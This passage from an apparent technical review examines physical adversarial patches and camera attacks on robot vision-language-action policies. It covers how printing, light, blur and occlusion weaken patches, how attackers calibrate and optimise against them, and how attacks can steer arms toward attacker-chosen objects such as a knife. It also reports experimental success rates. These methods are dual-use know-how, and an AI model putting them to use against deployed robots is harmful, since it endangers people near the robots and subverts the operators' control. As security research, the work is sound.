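An attacker optimises a patch as a grid of numbers. A printer then turns the numbers into ink, the lamps in the room light it, the robot's arm moves in front of it, and a camera records the result as pixels for the policy. Most of these steps weaken the pattern. An attacker can reduce this weakening by simulating the changes during optimisation, as far as they can predict them.

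### What the camera records

For one point on the patch and one colour channel, a simple model of the recorded value is

$$I = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(e\,(L\,\rho + s)\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of light the print reflects, $L$ is the light reaching that point, $s$ is glare, and $e$ is the camera's exposure. Real cameras also add noise and respond nonlinearly to brightness.

The printer limits the range of $\rho$. Black ink still reflects a little light and white paper does not reflect all of it, so the print might cover 0.1 to 0.8 where the file has 0 to 1. The light multiplies the printed colour in each channel separately. A yellowish lamp that supplies all of the red, 80% of the green and half of the blue turns a grey of 0.6 into (0.6, 0.48, 0.3). A shadow lowers $L$ on part of the patch. Glare bounces off a shiny surface without taking on its colour, so it adds the same amount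 to dark and light cells.

Automatic exposure adjusts $e$ to keep the whole picture at a medium brightness. This can cancel an even dimming of the room, but it makes the patch's brightness depend on everything else in view. If a dark gripper fills half of a wrist image, the camera raises the exposure, and the lightest cells of the patch may reach the maximum pixel value and become indistinguishable.

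Motion blur mixes neighbouring cells of a patch. The patch in *One Patch, Many Policies* has cells 5 mm wide. If the camera moves sideways at 20 cm a second with an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, the pattern smears by 4 mm, almost one cell. In a dim room where the camera needs a tenth of a second, the smear is 2 cm, or four cells.

The four-pixel policy from the section on optimisation shows how much these effects can differ. On the left side of the tabletop, it multiplies the pixels by (4, −3, 1, −2) and adds them up to get the gripper's sideways movement in centimetres. The attacker's patch is (1, 1, 1, 0), and the glass stands 1.5 cm to the right. Each row of the table shows the result of changing one thing.

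| Change | Recorded pixels | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1, 0) | +2 cm |
| Printer covers only 0.1 to 0.8 | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1) | +1.4 cm |
| Light halves | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | +1 cm |
| Light halves and the exposure doubles | (1, 1, 1, 0) | +2 cm |
| Glare adds 0.5 everywhere | (1, 1, 1, 0.5) | +1 cm |
| Blur averages each pair of neighbours | (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 cm |
| Shadow removes three quarters of the light from the first pixel | (0.25, 1, 1, 0) | −1 cm |
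| Black gripper covers the first pixel | (0, 1, 1, 0) | −2 cm |

Dimming the whole patch evenly weakens the attack but keeps its direction. A shadow or gripper that covers only part of the patch can reverse that direction, because the remaining pixels no longer balance as the attacker planned. Randomly brightening or darkening the whole patch during optimisation therefore does not make it robust to a shadow across one corner.

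### Measuring the printer and the camera

An attacker who can photograph test prints with the robot's camera can measure most of the colour error. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, printed a chart of known colours, photographed it with the robot's camera and fitted a third-order polynomial that predicts the recorded colour from the colour in the file. During optimisation, they applied this mapping to every patch colour before the policy received it. If the mapping were $0.1 + 0.7x$, the optimiser could not assume a recorded value above 0.8, and each cell would receive 0.7 times the gradient it would get without the mapping.

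In the four-pixel example, this would not change the best patch, because that policy is linear and a brighter pixel always pushes the action the same way. In a deep network, a pattern that works at full contrast may fail at a lower one, so the attacker has to search among the colours the camera can record.

*TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a small neural network instead of the polynomial. Both teams also warped the patch into the camera's perspective with a homography and averaged over random transformations. Ye and colleagues used changes in brightness and added noise. The fixed colour mapping predicts how the print looks under the light in which the attacker photographed the chart, so the random brightness changes have to account for other lighting.

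To calibrate a patch, the attacker needs a colour model and a perspective estimate for the place where it will lie. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker may obtain both, but someone who ships a malicious object to an unknown warehouse would have neither.

Huang and colleagues also add a penalty called total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. A pixel that differs by 0.3 from the one below it and by 0.4 from the one to its right adds 0.5, the square root of 0.3² + 0.4². The penalty leads to broad areas of colour rather than fine speckle. Broad areas survive blur and coarse printing better and look less suspicious. Another term keeps the patch close to a reference picture, such as one of a sports car.

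### Drawing the patch behind the arm

A digital overlay hides the gripper behind the patch, the reverse of what happens on a real table. *One Patch, Many Policies* avoids this with the projection and depth test described in the previous section. The calculation for a single image pixel runs as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. The optimiser draws a random rotation, contrast and brightness for the patch and uses the same draw for the fixed camera and the wrist camera. Suppose the contrast factor is 0.8 around mid-grey and the brightness change is −0.1. A light cell of 0.9 becomes 0.72, and a dark cell of 0.1 becomes 0.08.
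2. If the image pixel shows a point between cells, with 60% of the weight on the light cell and 40% on dark ones, the pixel's colour is 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.46.
3. If the patch is 62 cm from the camera and nothing stands in front of it, it passes the depth test and the pixel takes the value 0.46. If the gripper is there, 55 cm away, the pixel keeps the gripper's colour.
4. The gradient goes back the same way. If the loss changes by $g$ per unit of this pixel, the light cell receives 0.6 × 0.8 × $g$ = 0.48$g$. If the gripper hides the pixel, the cell receives nothing from it.

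The depth test has a small tolerance so that rounding errors do not hide the patch behind the table it lies on. Too large a tolerance would paint the pattern over thin objects on the patch, such as a spoon.

Now suppose the gripper covers half of the four-pixel patch in some images. In an early image, the arm is out of the way and the policy's weights on its pixels are (4, −3, 1, −2). In a late image, the camera has moved and the weights are (−6, 5, 2, 3), but the black gripper covers the first two pixels. The attacker wants the largest average movement to the right over both images.

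| | Average gradient per pixel | Best patch | Early image | Late image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the depth test | (2, −1.5, 1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0, 1, 1) | +3 cm | +5 cm |
| Without the depth test | (−1, 1, 1.5, 0.5) | (0, 1, 1, 1) | −4 cm | +5 cm |

Without the depth test, the optimiser predicts a 10 cm shift of the arm in the late image. It sets the first two pixels to suit that image, even though the gripper hides them there. As a result, the patch moves the arm 4 cm the wrong way in the early image. With the depth test, the colours of those two pixels depend only on the early image. The last pixel is a compromise that takes 2 cm off the shift in the early image and adds 3 cm in the late one.

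The compromise depends on how many late images the attacker samples. If only one image in five is late, the average gradient for the last pixel falls to −1 and the best patch becomes (1, 0, 1, 0). This patch moves the gripper 5 cm in early images but only 2 cm in late ones, when the task succeeds or fails. A recorded demonstration may contain only a few images around the grasp, so an attacker who samples it evenly gives these images little weight.

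*One Patch, Many Policies* optimises its patch for 8,000 steps, each using one recorded state from each of ten tasks. The arm follows the correct path in those recordings, but once the patch starts to work, the arm goes elsewhere and may cover different cells. The patch's size limits this problem, because an object 8 cm across standing on a patch 25 cm square hides only 8% of it from directly above, though more from the side.

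The model leaves out several of the losses described above. It does not simulate printing, blur or glare, and it applies one brightness to the whole patch. The patch's colour fully replaces the table's, so any shadow the arm cast there disappears from the training image. The simulated tests use the simulator's own rendering, without the random changes. *One Patch, Many Policies* reports that printed copies also disrupted a real robot, but it gives the success rates only in its supplement.

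### Light and occlusion on a real robot

Lee and colleagues tested their textured objects under several kinds of light, in simulation and on a real robot. In simulation, the textured bottle attracted the arm in 79% of episodes under normal light, 77% under bright light and 68% under dim light. Sensor noise lowered the figure to 76%.

For the real tests they used a Fetch robot with a wrist camera, and randomised the lighting during optimisation. The policy had to reach a soup can in setting A and a cube in setting B. They printed textures for two adversarial objects, a cube and a cylinder, and ran 30 trials with each object in each setting, from five starting arm positions and six object positions. They then covered 40 to 70% of the adversarial object, moved it during the reach, or changed the light. "Targeted" and "any failure" mean the same as in the comparison of the bottle with the flat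 patch.

| Condition | A, targeted | A, any failure | B, targeted | B, any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 60% | 73% | 50% | 60% |
| Cylinder | 73% | 77% | 53% | 63% |
| Object moved during the reach | 47% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Object 40–70% covered | 43% | 57% | 37% | 50% |
| Steady dim light, three levels | 50–53% | 67–70% | 47–50% | 60–63% |
| Steady bright light, two levels | 53–57% | 73% | 50–53% | 67% |
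| Changing light from a monitor | 37% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

Covering about half of the object reduced the attack's targeted success by 13 to 30 points, depending on the setting and the object used for comparison. The attack still worked in more than a third of the trials. One reason may be that a solid object always hides its far side from the camera, so the optimisation already had to produce an object that works when only partly visible.

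Changing light from an LED monitor weakened the attack most, by about 17 points in both settings compared with the average under steady light. This may be because a monitor can change the colour and direction of the light from one image to the next, which automatic exposure cannot cancel, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. The policy itself still worked fairly well, with the arm reaching its proper target in half of these trials, more often than under any steady light.

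Lee and colleagues do not give the number of trials for the occlusion and lighting tests. All but one of the percentages are consistent with 30 trials per condition, and the exception, 50.33%, is probably a misprint. If there were 30 trials per condition, the attack succeeded in 21 of 60 trials (35%) under changing light, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 48%. The 52% success rate under steady light is just above that interval.

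### Simulated and printed results side by side

Several teams report results for both simulated and printed patches. Ye and colleagues hung their printed patch on a wall in front of a small SO-101 arm. The user told the robot to pick up a toy bee, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a watch instead. Without a patch, the policy picked up the bee in all 15 trials when told to, and the watch in 14 of 15.

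Huang and colleagues attacked GraspVLA, a model that outputs the position of its target object before the robot moves. The user asked for a carrot, but the attacker wanted the robot to grasp a knife. In one test they laid the patch flat on the table, and in another they used it as a tablecloth with objects standing on it.

The table also includes the real-robot test by Wang and colleagues on OpenVLA, described earlier. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate, calculated from the published counts or from percentages of a known number of trials.

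| Attack | Attacker's goal | Simulated | Printed | Range for printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, both objects and settings | Arm goes to the object | 74% | 71 of 120 (59%) | 50–68% |
| Huang and colleagues, patch uncovered | Robot completes the attacker's task | 76% | 5 of 15 (33%) | 15–58% |
| Huang and colleagues, objects on the patch | Robot completes the attacker's task | 76% | 19 of 50 (38%) | 26–52% |
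| Ye and colleagues | Robot completes the attacker's task | 51% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 30–75% |
| Wang and colleagues | Task fails | 100% | about 43 of 100 | 34–53% |

In four of the five rows, the simulated rate is above the whole range for the printed patch. Printing and filming a pattern therefore lowers the attack's success rate. The drop ranges from about 15 points for Lee and colleagues to more than half of the simulated rate for Wang and colleagues.

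The exception, from Ye and colleagues, is weak evidence that the loss can be avoided. Their result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 30% to 75%, and they tested under good conditions, having calibrated the patch's colours with the robot's own camera and hung it on a wall. Their comparison with a simpler attack, which succeeded in 4 of 15 trials, is also uncertain because there were so few trials. If the two attacks were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about one time in four.

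The size of the loss is hard to attribute to a single cause, because the robot, the tasks and often the patch change along with the printing. Huang and colleagues, for example, optimised their simulated patches without camouflage, whereas the patch in the tablecloth test had to resemble a picture. Of the two ways of optimising that patch, the one that gave smoother, more natural pictures succeeded in 17 of 50 trials and the other in 19 of 50, so smoothness made little or no difference to the success rate. The objects on the patch did not visibly weaken it either, although 15 trials without them are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

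In 13 of the 15 trials with an uncovered patch, the patch changed GraspVLA's stated intention for at least one step, but the robot picked up the knife in only five. *When Robots Obey the Patch* reports that a printed patch made all nine real runs fail, three in each of three tasks. With so few runs, that result is compatible with a true failure rate as low as 70%. The same paper suggests that trajectory smoothing and the robot's mechanics can absorb part of a wrong command.

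### Attacks on the camera itself

A different kind of experiment shows how sensitive these policies are to light without any optimised pattern. Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *Phantom Menace*, a study from the 2026 AAAI conference, disturbed the camera itself in six ways:

- A laser shone into the lens saturates the sensor.
- A projector throws a false image into the scene or onto the lens.
- A rapidly flickering laser leaves coloured stripes, because the camera reads its rows one after another and the laser lights only some of them.
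- Electromagnetic interference on the camera's data connection removes lines, which produces coloured strips.
- Stronger interference can join parts of different frames into one picture.
- Ultrasound shakes the motion sensor that steadies the image, so the camera corrects for movement that is not there and blurs the picture.

None of these attacks requires access to the policy's weights. Lu and colleagues recorded or imitated the effects and added them to LIBERO's simulated images at three strengths. They then ran the real attacks on a Franka arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, against policies they had retrained on about an hour of recordings of one block-moving task. The table gives success rates for π0 and π0-FAST. The simulated figures are for the strongest setting, averaged over LIBERO's four suites.

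| Attack | π0, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, simulated | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 of 10 | 86% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 0 of 10 | 61% | 0 of 10 |
| Light projection | 91% | 1 of 10 | 84% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser colour stripes | 76% | 3 of 10 | 78% | 0 of 10 |
| Interference, coloured strips | 93% | 6 of 10 | 84% | 0 of 10 |
| Interference, joined frames | 76% | 0 of 10 | 76% | 0 of 10 |
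| Ultrasound blur | 61% | 1 of 10 | 68% | 0 of 10 |

Simulated and real-robot results differ widely for light projection, although Lu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as strongly aligned. Projection had almost no effect on π0 in simulation, but it made nine of ten runs fail on the real robot. Even with only ten trials, the real robot's true success rate under projection is very unlikely to exceed about 40%.

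One possible reason is that they simulated the light by recording the projected pattern on a white background and adding it to the finished image. Real light multiplies the colour of the object it falls on and can make the camera change its exposure. The short retraining may also have left the real policies more fragile than the simulated ones. The experiment does not separate these causes.

A policy that fails under a projector may also fail because of a bright sheet of paper or a change in the room's light. Untargeted failures with a printed patch are therefore hard to interpret unless a printed noise pattern is also tested under the same light.

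This objection is weaker for attacks with a specific goal. In simulation, the policy type that Ye and colleagues later tested on the real arm never completed the attacker's task when shown a noise patch, and GraspVLA did so in 0.3% of runs. A policy that merely breaks down would rarely pick up the watch, so the eight successes in 15 trials are good evidence that the printed pattern itself steered the robot.

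## Does the closed control loop weaken or amplify the attack?

The closed control loop can weaken or amplify the attack. Each new image gives the policy a chance to correct an earlier mistake, but mistakes also move the arm or an object, so the next image may show a scene that was not in any demonstration.

Several features of the loop weaken the attack. A policy that has drifted to the left of a cup can steer back toward it. A pattern that leaves the wrist camera's view stops working, which is why the untargeted bottle in the viewpoint experiments did little harm. The arm's controller and the smooth path within each action chunk also damp errors that change direction quickly.

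Other features of the closed loop help the attacker. The policy has to correct its mistakes using images that still contain the patch, and its training may not have included such corrections. Some mistakes also have effects that remain after the arm returns to its proper path. In a rollout described in *BadWAM* (2026), an attack on world action models, the robot knocked over nearby objects and then failed to grasp the second object it needed.

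### How an error shrinks or grows

Suppose a patch adds an error $e$ to every movement, and a share $\rho$ of the existing deviation remains after each step. The gripper's distance $d$ from its proper path then follows

$$d_{t+1} = \rho\, d_t + e$$

If the policy corrects well, $\rho$ is below 1 and the deviation levels off at $e/(1-\rho)$. If nothing corrects the deviation, $\rho$ is 1 and it grows steadily. If $\rho$ is above 1, the deviation grows faster and faster, for example because the policy responds to an unfamiliar view with another wrong movement. The table assumes an error of 1 mm per step for 30 steps, after which the attacker removes the patch.

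| Share of the deviation that remains, $\rho$ | Deviation after 30 steps | 10 steps after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 0.95 | 16 mm | 9 mm |
| 1 | 30 mm | 30 mm |
| 1.05 | 66 mm | 108 mm |

If the task tolerates 2 cm of error, the same patch is harmless in the first two rows and makes the task fail in the last two. Removing the patch helps only if $\rho$ is below 1.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, estimated this factor state by state in twelve simulated tasks. Some theory of action chunking assumes that the physics of the task shrinks small errors at a fixed rate, so a robot can safely execute a chunk of actions without new observations. To test this, Goyal added a small random error, about as large as the trained policy's usual error, to the position part of one action and compared the disturbed robot with an undisturbed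 copy. In one version, both copies then replayed the remaining recorded actions. In the other, the policy replanned at every step for both copies, using the same random draws so that the injected error was the only difference between them.

In most states, the error's growth rate was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the rest, errors often grew and rarely clearly shrank, and replanning seldom turned growth into clear shrinkage. When the robot replayed human demonstrations, the median rate corresponded to a $\rho$ of about 1.009 on robomimic's Can task and 1.017 on Square. At these rates, an error would grow by a factor of about 1.2 on Can and 1.5 on Square over the 24 measured steps. Goyal found that most of the growth comes early, so these rates should not be extended over a whole rollout.

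The policy received clean images throughout this experiment. A patch that stays in view should make correction harder. The loop therefore does not reliably enlarge or remove a small error caused by an attacker.

### The compounding-error bound

Researchers in imitation learning worried about this problem long before anyone attacked a robot with a patch. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learned policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, averaged over the states the expert visits. Let the task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Then

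$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Over a task of $T$ steps, the policy's chance of ever leaving the expert's path is at most $T\epsilon$. Once it has left, the worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds up to at most $T$. The extra cost is therefore at most $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, that limit is 0.9 for a task of 30 steps and 3.6 for a task of 60 steps.

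*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost does grow this fast. But it is only an upper limit. With an error rate of 5% and 30 steps, it allows an extra cost of 45, more than the task's maximum cost of 30, so here the bound rules nothing out.

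The bound also treats every action as either right or wrong. A robot's actions are continuous and almost never match the expert's exactly, so to apply the bound one has to decide how large a difference counts as a mistake. The bound also measures $\epsilon$ on images like those in the demonstrations, and a patch changes the images. One can instead treat the policy and the patch together as a new policy, and let $\epsilon$ be its error rate on the expert's images with the patch added. An attacker who tests a patch on recorded demonstrations estimates roughly this quantity. Under the bound, a small error rate on recorded images can lead to a large cost in a rollout, but does not have to.

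The extra cost grows more slowly when mistakes are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues show that it is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the states that the learned policy itself visits. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is.

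This condition applies to the expert. A person who nudges a cup aside will reach for it in its new place, but a policy trained on that person's clean demonstrations may have no examples of a nudged cup. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert what to do in the states the policy reaches, and retrains it on all the answers collected so far.

### Many chances to fail, and many steps to get right

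A policy that executes eight steps per chunk makes 30 decisions in a rollout of 240 steps. If the patch has a 5% chance of causing a ruinous error at each decision, and the chances are independent, the task fails with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

A patch that looks weak on any single image can therefore make most rollouts fail. If the policy could recover from half of these errors, the chance of an unrecoverable error per decision would be 2.5% and the failure rate would fall to 53%.

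An attacker who wants the robot to do something specific faces the opposite arithmetic. If the plan needs ten steps in a row to go the attacker's way, and each does so 90% of the time, the whole plan works with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

To succeed in 90% of rollouts, the attacker would need each step to work about 99% of the time.

Both calculations assume that the outcomes of successive decisions are independent, which is unlikely with a fixed patch in a slowly changing scene. If each patch instead caused errors at every decision in a rollout or at none, the first would ruin only 5% of rollouts, but the second attacker's plan would work in 90%. Correlation therefore makes an attack less likely to succeed when one ruinous error is enough, and more likely when the attacker needs an unbroken run of successes. Real patches should fall between independence and perfect correlation.

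An attacker can also change the patch during a rollout. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* found that steering drifted off course when a single patch stayed on throughout, and that a person could correct the drift by switching between patches.

### Removing the patch in the middle of a task

Most experiments leave the patch in view for the whole rollout, so they cannot separate the patch's continuing effect on the policy from the effect of the bad position it has already put the robot in. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by removing the patch mid-rollout and letting the same policy finish on clean images.

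EDPA, the attack on the image embedding, cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 91% to 9% on LIBERO's Long suite and from 94% to 20% on its Goal suite. A 50 × 50 pixel patch was digitally pasted into both the fixed and wrist camera views and stayed there throughout. With a random patch, the success rate was 80% on Long and 95% on Goal.

For the removal test, Wu and colleagues first found when the patch began to have an effect, defined as the first of two consecutive chunks in which it changed the action by an amount that a random patch almost never reached. They saved the simulator's state at that moment and one, two and five chunks later, then removed the patch and gave the policy the same number of remaining steps in every version of the test.

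A robot could be in trouble after an attack simply because its movements had been wrong by a certain amount, whatever caused the error. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran two controls in which they gave the policy clean images and added an error to its actions, matching the size of the patch's error in each chunk. The added error pointed in a new random direction at each chunk in one control, and kept one random direction for the whole episode in the other. A third control used a random patch.

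The table gives the share of episodes the policy still completed on clean images. It completed all of them when there had been no disturbance.

| Suite, time since the patch took effect | Adversarial patch | Same-size error, fixed direction | Same-size error, changing direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, at onset | 78% | 92% | 97% | 95% |
| Long, 2 chunks | 65% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
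| Long, 5 chunks | 36% | 87% | 90% | 96% |
| Goal, at onset | 97% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Goal, 2 chunks | 75% | 92% | 96% | 97% |
| Goal, 5 chunks | 39% | 85% | 93% | 93% |

After five chunks (two seconds) of exposure to the patch, about six in ten episodes were lost even though the patch was gone, compared with at most about one in seven for random errors of the same size. On Long, the gap between the patch and the fixed-direction control was 51 points (95% confidence interval 38 to 62). The gap was positive on all ten Long tasks and nine of the ten Goal tasks.

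The patch pushed the arm consistently. On Long, the errors it caused in consecutive chunks had an average cosine of 0.81, compared with 0.37 for the random patch. But consistency can't explain the whole gap, because the fixed-direction control was more consistent and did far less damage. Wu and colleagues do not identify the remaining cause. The patch's errors may depend on the scene and tend to oppose whatever correction the task needs at that moment, which a random push does only by accident. Wu and colleagues also matched the average error over all parts of the action, so the patch may have concentrated its error on the parts that matter most.

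Damage to the scene does not seem to be the main reason for poor recovery. No object left the workspace in any episode, and every failure came from running out of steps. On Long, the robot averaged 8.9 steps in contact with the scene under attack and 0.5 without a patch, so it may have knocked over or moved some objects. On Goal, the robot hardly touched the scene under any condition, yet recovery was almost as poor. The patch usually took effect there about ten steps into the episode, before the arm had reached anything. A robot can therefore become hard to rescue just by being in the wrong place, although a longer time limit might have let some of these episodes finish.

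The attack also harmed the original OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time. When Wu and colleagues removed the patch at onset, the policy completed 29% of episodes, compared with 56% after a random patch. When they removed it five chunks' worth of time later, the rates were 3% and 42%. These rates are based on only 33 or 34 episodes each.

They also tested how a delayed response affects task completion. They retrained OpenVLA-OFT, using a small set of added weights, on states that the attack had produced, then switched to the retrained version partway through an attack while leaving a new patch in view. On Long, the original policy completed 7.7% of these episodes. Switching one chunk after the attack began raised this to 47.4%, but switching after five chunks raised it only to 20.5%. On Goal, completion rose from 21.4% to 88.1% with a switch after one chunk and to 39.3% with a switch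 after five. Ordinary fine-tuning on patched demonstration images did about as well as training on attack-produced states, so the timing of the switch mattered more than the retraining method.

All of these results come from simulation, with one type of patch pasted into two camera images at once. Results on a different class of policy support the same conclusion. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, attacked world action models and found that the commands returned to normal soon after the patch was removed, while its physical consequences persisted. *BadWAM* compared clean and attacked action chunks at every replanning step and found that their summed difference was much larger in failed episodes than in successful ones, which suggests gradual drift rather than one disastrous action. Part of that gap may reflect episode length, because a failed episode usually runs until time-out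 and so has more steps to sum.

### Patches made from the first frames

If early errors persist, an attacker may not need to know how the rest of the task will look. Wang, Han and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA with an attacker who sees only the first 10, 20, 30 or 40 frames of a rollout. LIBERO's rollouts last up to 220 steps in the Spatial suite and 520 in Long.

Their method first decides where the patch should go. It takes the last frame the attacker has seen, finds the square of 3 × 3 image tiles to which the instruction's words attend most, and confines the patch to that square of 42 × 42 pixels. It then optimises the patch's colours for 50 steps with a loss in two parts:

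- The grounding part rewards moving the model's attention for nouns such as "bowl" away from where it was on the clean image.
- The trajectory part rewards movement in a direction that would bend the path sharply. The method samples 100 directions, extends the observed path along each one, fits a smooth curve, and picks the direction that raises the maximum curvature most.

The table gives the attack success rate on each suite, over 1,000 rollouts per setting. The last column gives the four-suite average for UADA, whose loss is based on the size of the action error. UADA used the same frames and the same 50 steps.

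| Frames seen | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | UADA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 83% | 47% | 71% | 59% | 24% |
| 20 | 70% | 86% | 60% | 74% | 73% | 42% |
| 30 | 74% | 91% | 73% | 87% | 81% | 59% |
| 40 | 72% | 90% | 72% | 89% | 81% | 56% |

A patch made from 30 frames, 6% of the longest rollout in the Long suite, worked in 87% of attempts there. Most of the benefit of adding frames came within those first 30. UADA's numbers are low partly because it had less data and fewer steps than in its original tests, where it used complete recordings and 100,000 steps and made nearly every rollout fail.

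The paper defines the attack success rate as the share of all episodes that fail, but this cannot be quite right. UADA scores 12% on Long with ten frames, even though OpenVLA failed 46% of the Long tasks without a patch in its developers' own tests of the attack. The count probably excludes rollouts that the clean policy fails. The table also has no random-pattern control, so it does not show how much an ordinary square in the same place would raise the failure rate.

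The results include a sign that the loop works against the attack. A second score counts a failed rollout as 1, and a slow success as the share of the spare time before time-out that the attack used up. On Spatial with 30 frames, this score is 87.5%, while the attack's plain success rate is 73.8%. The difference implies that the robot used about half of its spare time on average in the rollouts it still completed. The policy recovered slowly in these rollouts, and a stricter time limit would have turned some of them into failures.

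Wang, Han and colleagues think the Spatial suite is harder to attack because its movements are short and tightly constrained, so the policy can correct small errors before the end. This fits the idea that longer tasks leave more room for errors. But the Object suite was the easiest to attack even though its rollouts are also fairly short, so length cannot be the only factor.

In practice the attacker needs more than the first frames, because computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. The longest Long rollout lasts 26 seconds at 20 steps a second, so the robot would finish before the patch was ready, and printing it would add more delay. The attack makes sense against a robot that repeats a task in much the same scene. The printed version, which made most attempts on a real arm fail, was also viewed by a fixed overhead camera.

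### Optimising on the path the attacked robot takes

In a targeted attack, the attacker typically records the robot doing the task the attacker wants, then optimises a patch until the policy reproduces those recorded actions under the user's instruction. If the patch works only partly, the robot reaches places that are not in the recording, where the recorded actions may be wrong. This problem doesn't matter for an untargeted attack.

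Ye and colleagues address this with a method they call TRACO. It repeats four steps for up to 10 rounds when it makes a patch:

1. Run the robot under the user's instruction with the current patch in view, and record the states it reaches.
2. Compare its path with a successful run of the attacker's task, and find the last checkpoint up to which the gripper stayed close, within 4 cm on LIBERO.
3. Show the unmodified policy clean images from that checkpoint and the earlier ones, give it the attacker's instruction, and take its answers as the new targets.
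4. Update the patch 100 times so that the policy, under the user's instruction, moves towards those targets.

This resembles DAgger with the roles changed. Training updates the patch while the policy's weights stay fixed, and the policy itself serves as the expert. DAgger trains on states from all earlier rounds, but when Ye and colleagues did this, success on new layouts was 30%, compared with 55% when they used only the current round. Older patches had led the robot to places it no longer reached with the current patch.

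The next table separates the effects of the ingredients for a flow-matching policy modelled on π0. It gives the share of rollouts in which the robot completed the attacker's task, on layouts the attacker had not used during optimisation. "Whole image" means a faint change to every pixel.

| Targets used in the optimisation | Whole image | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | 35% | 50% |
| Renewed each round, random states | 55% | 62% |
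| Renewed each round, states chosen by progress | 80% | 67% |

Renewing the targets helped both kinds of attack, while choosing states by progress helped the whole-image attack much more than the patch. Choosing states this way makes sense because a ten-step plan succeeds only if every step does. If nine steps work 99% of the time and one works 40% of the time, the plan succeeds in 37% of rollouts. Perfecting the nine good steps would raise this only to 40%, while raising the weak one to 80% would give 73%. An average loss over all states does not identify the weak step. Supervising the earlier checkpoints as well guards against a repair to one step spoiling another. In the whole-image attack, the robot's progress fell between consecutive rounds 22% of the time without selecting states by progress and 8% of the time with it.

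With patches, TRACO's average success rate on new layouts across five policies was 51%, compared with 46% for a standard attack with fixed targets. TRACO did better on three of the policies and about the same on a fourth. On the fifth, which predicts its actions directly, the rate fell from 23% to 18%. With whole-image changes, which a printed pattern cannot reproduce, the average rose from 43% to 76%.

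On the real arm, there were 8 successes in 15 trials, compared with 4 for the action-matching attack. The simulations show a difference in the same direction, but a gap of four trials could easily be chance.

TRACO requires access to the robot, which has to run about 50 times per task while the patch is being changed. It also depends on the policy being able to do the attacker's task from wherever the patch has taken the robot. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this will often fail, since two seconds of attack can leave a policy unable to recover even when it sees clean images again.

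### When an error on one image predicts a failed task

The size of an error on a single image does not, by itself, reliably predict whether the robot will finish its task. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the robot finished 36% of episodes when a patch caused the errors and 87% when random pushes caused errors of the same size.

The choice of images matters just as much, because single-image error became a useful guide to the attack's success when it was measured on images from attacked rollouts. In one scene from Ye and colleagues, three whole-image attacks with fixed targets matched the attacker's actions more closely than TRACO did on the recorded images, but all three failed when the robot ran, while TRACO succeeded. On images from the attacked rollouts, the attack with renewed targets had an action error 30% lower on average than the one with fixed targets, and lower in 42 of 50 cases.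 It also succeeded more often.

An error on one image is most likely to make the task fail when the task has little tolerance, when the patch stays in view and shifts the actions in the same direction in successive action chunks, or when the error comes during a step the robot cannot retry, such as closing its fingers on a glass. Failure is least likely when the error changes direction, affects a movement the task does not need, or comes early in a task, with time to spare and the patch out of view in later images.

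Two limits hold however the errors are correlated. If a patch has a given chance of causing an error that ruins the task on an image the robot is sure to see, the task fails at least that often. If a targeted attack needs a particular result at one step, it cannot succeed more often than that result occurs. A single-image test therefore gives a lower bound on task failure from ruinous errors and an upper bound on the success of a targeted attack. Huang and colleagues' printed patch illustrates the upper bound, since it changed GraspVLA's stated intention far more often than it changed which object the robot picked up.

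## Can a patch make the robot do what the attacker wants, or only make it fail?

A printed patch can sometimes make a robot carry out a different task, provided the policy can already perform that task. Most patch attacks have less ambitious goals. *DRIFT* aims only to make the task fail, which it treats as a weaker goal than choosing the robot's behaviour. In their targeted attack, Wang and colleagues try to hold a movement output at a chosen value, but they still mainly measure how often the task fails.

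An attacker who wants to control the robot may have one of three goals:

- The robot performs one fixed action, such as standing still, whatever is in front of it.
- The robot does another task from its training, such as picking up a knife instead of a carrot.
- The robot follows an arbitrary path that no demonstration contains.

### Why steering is harder than breaking

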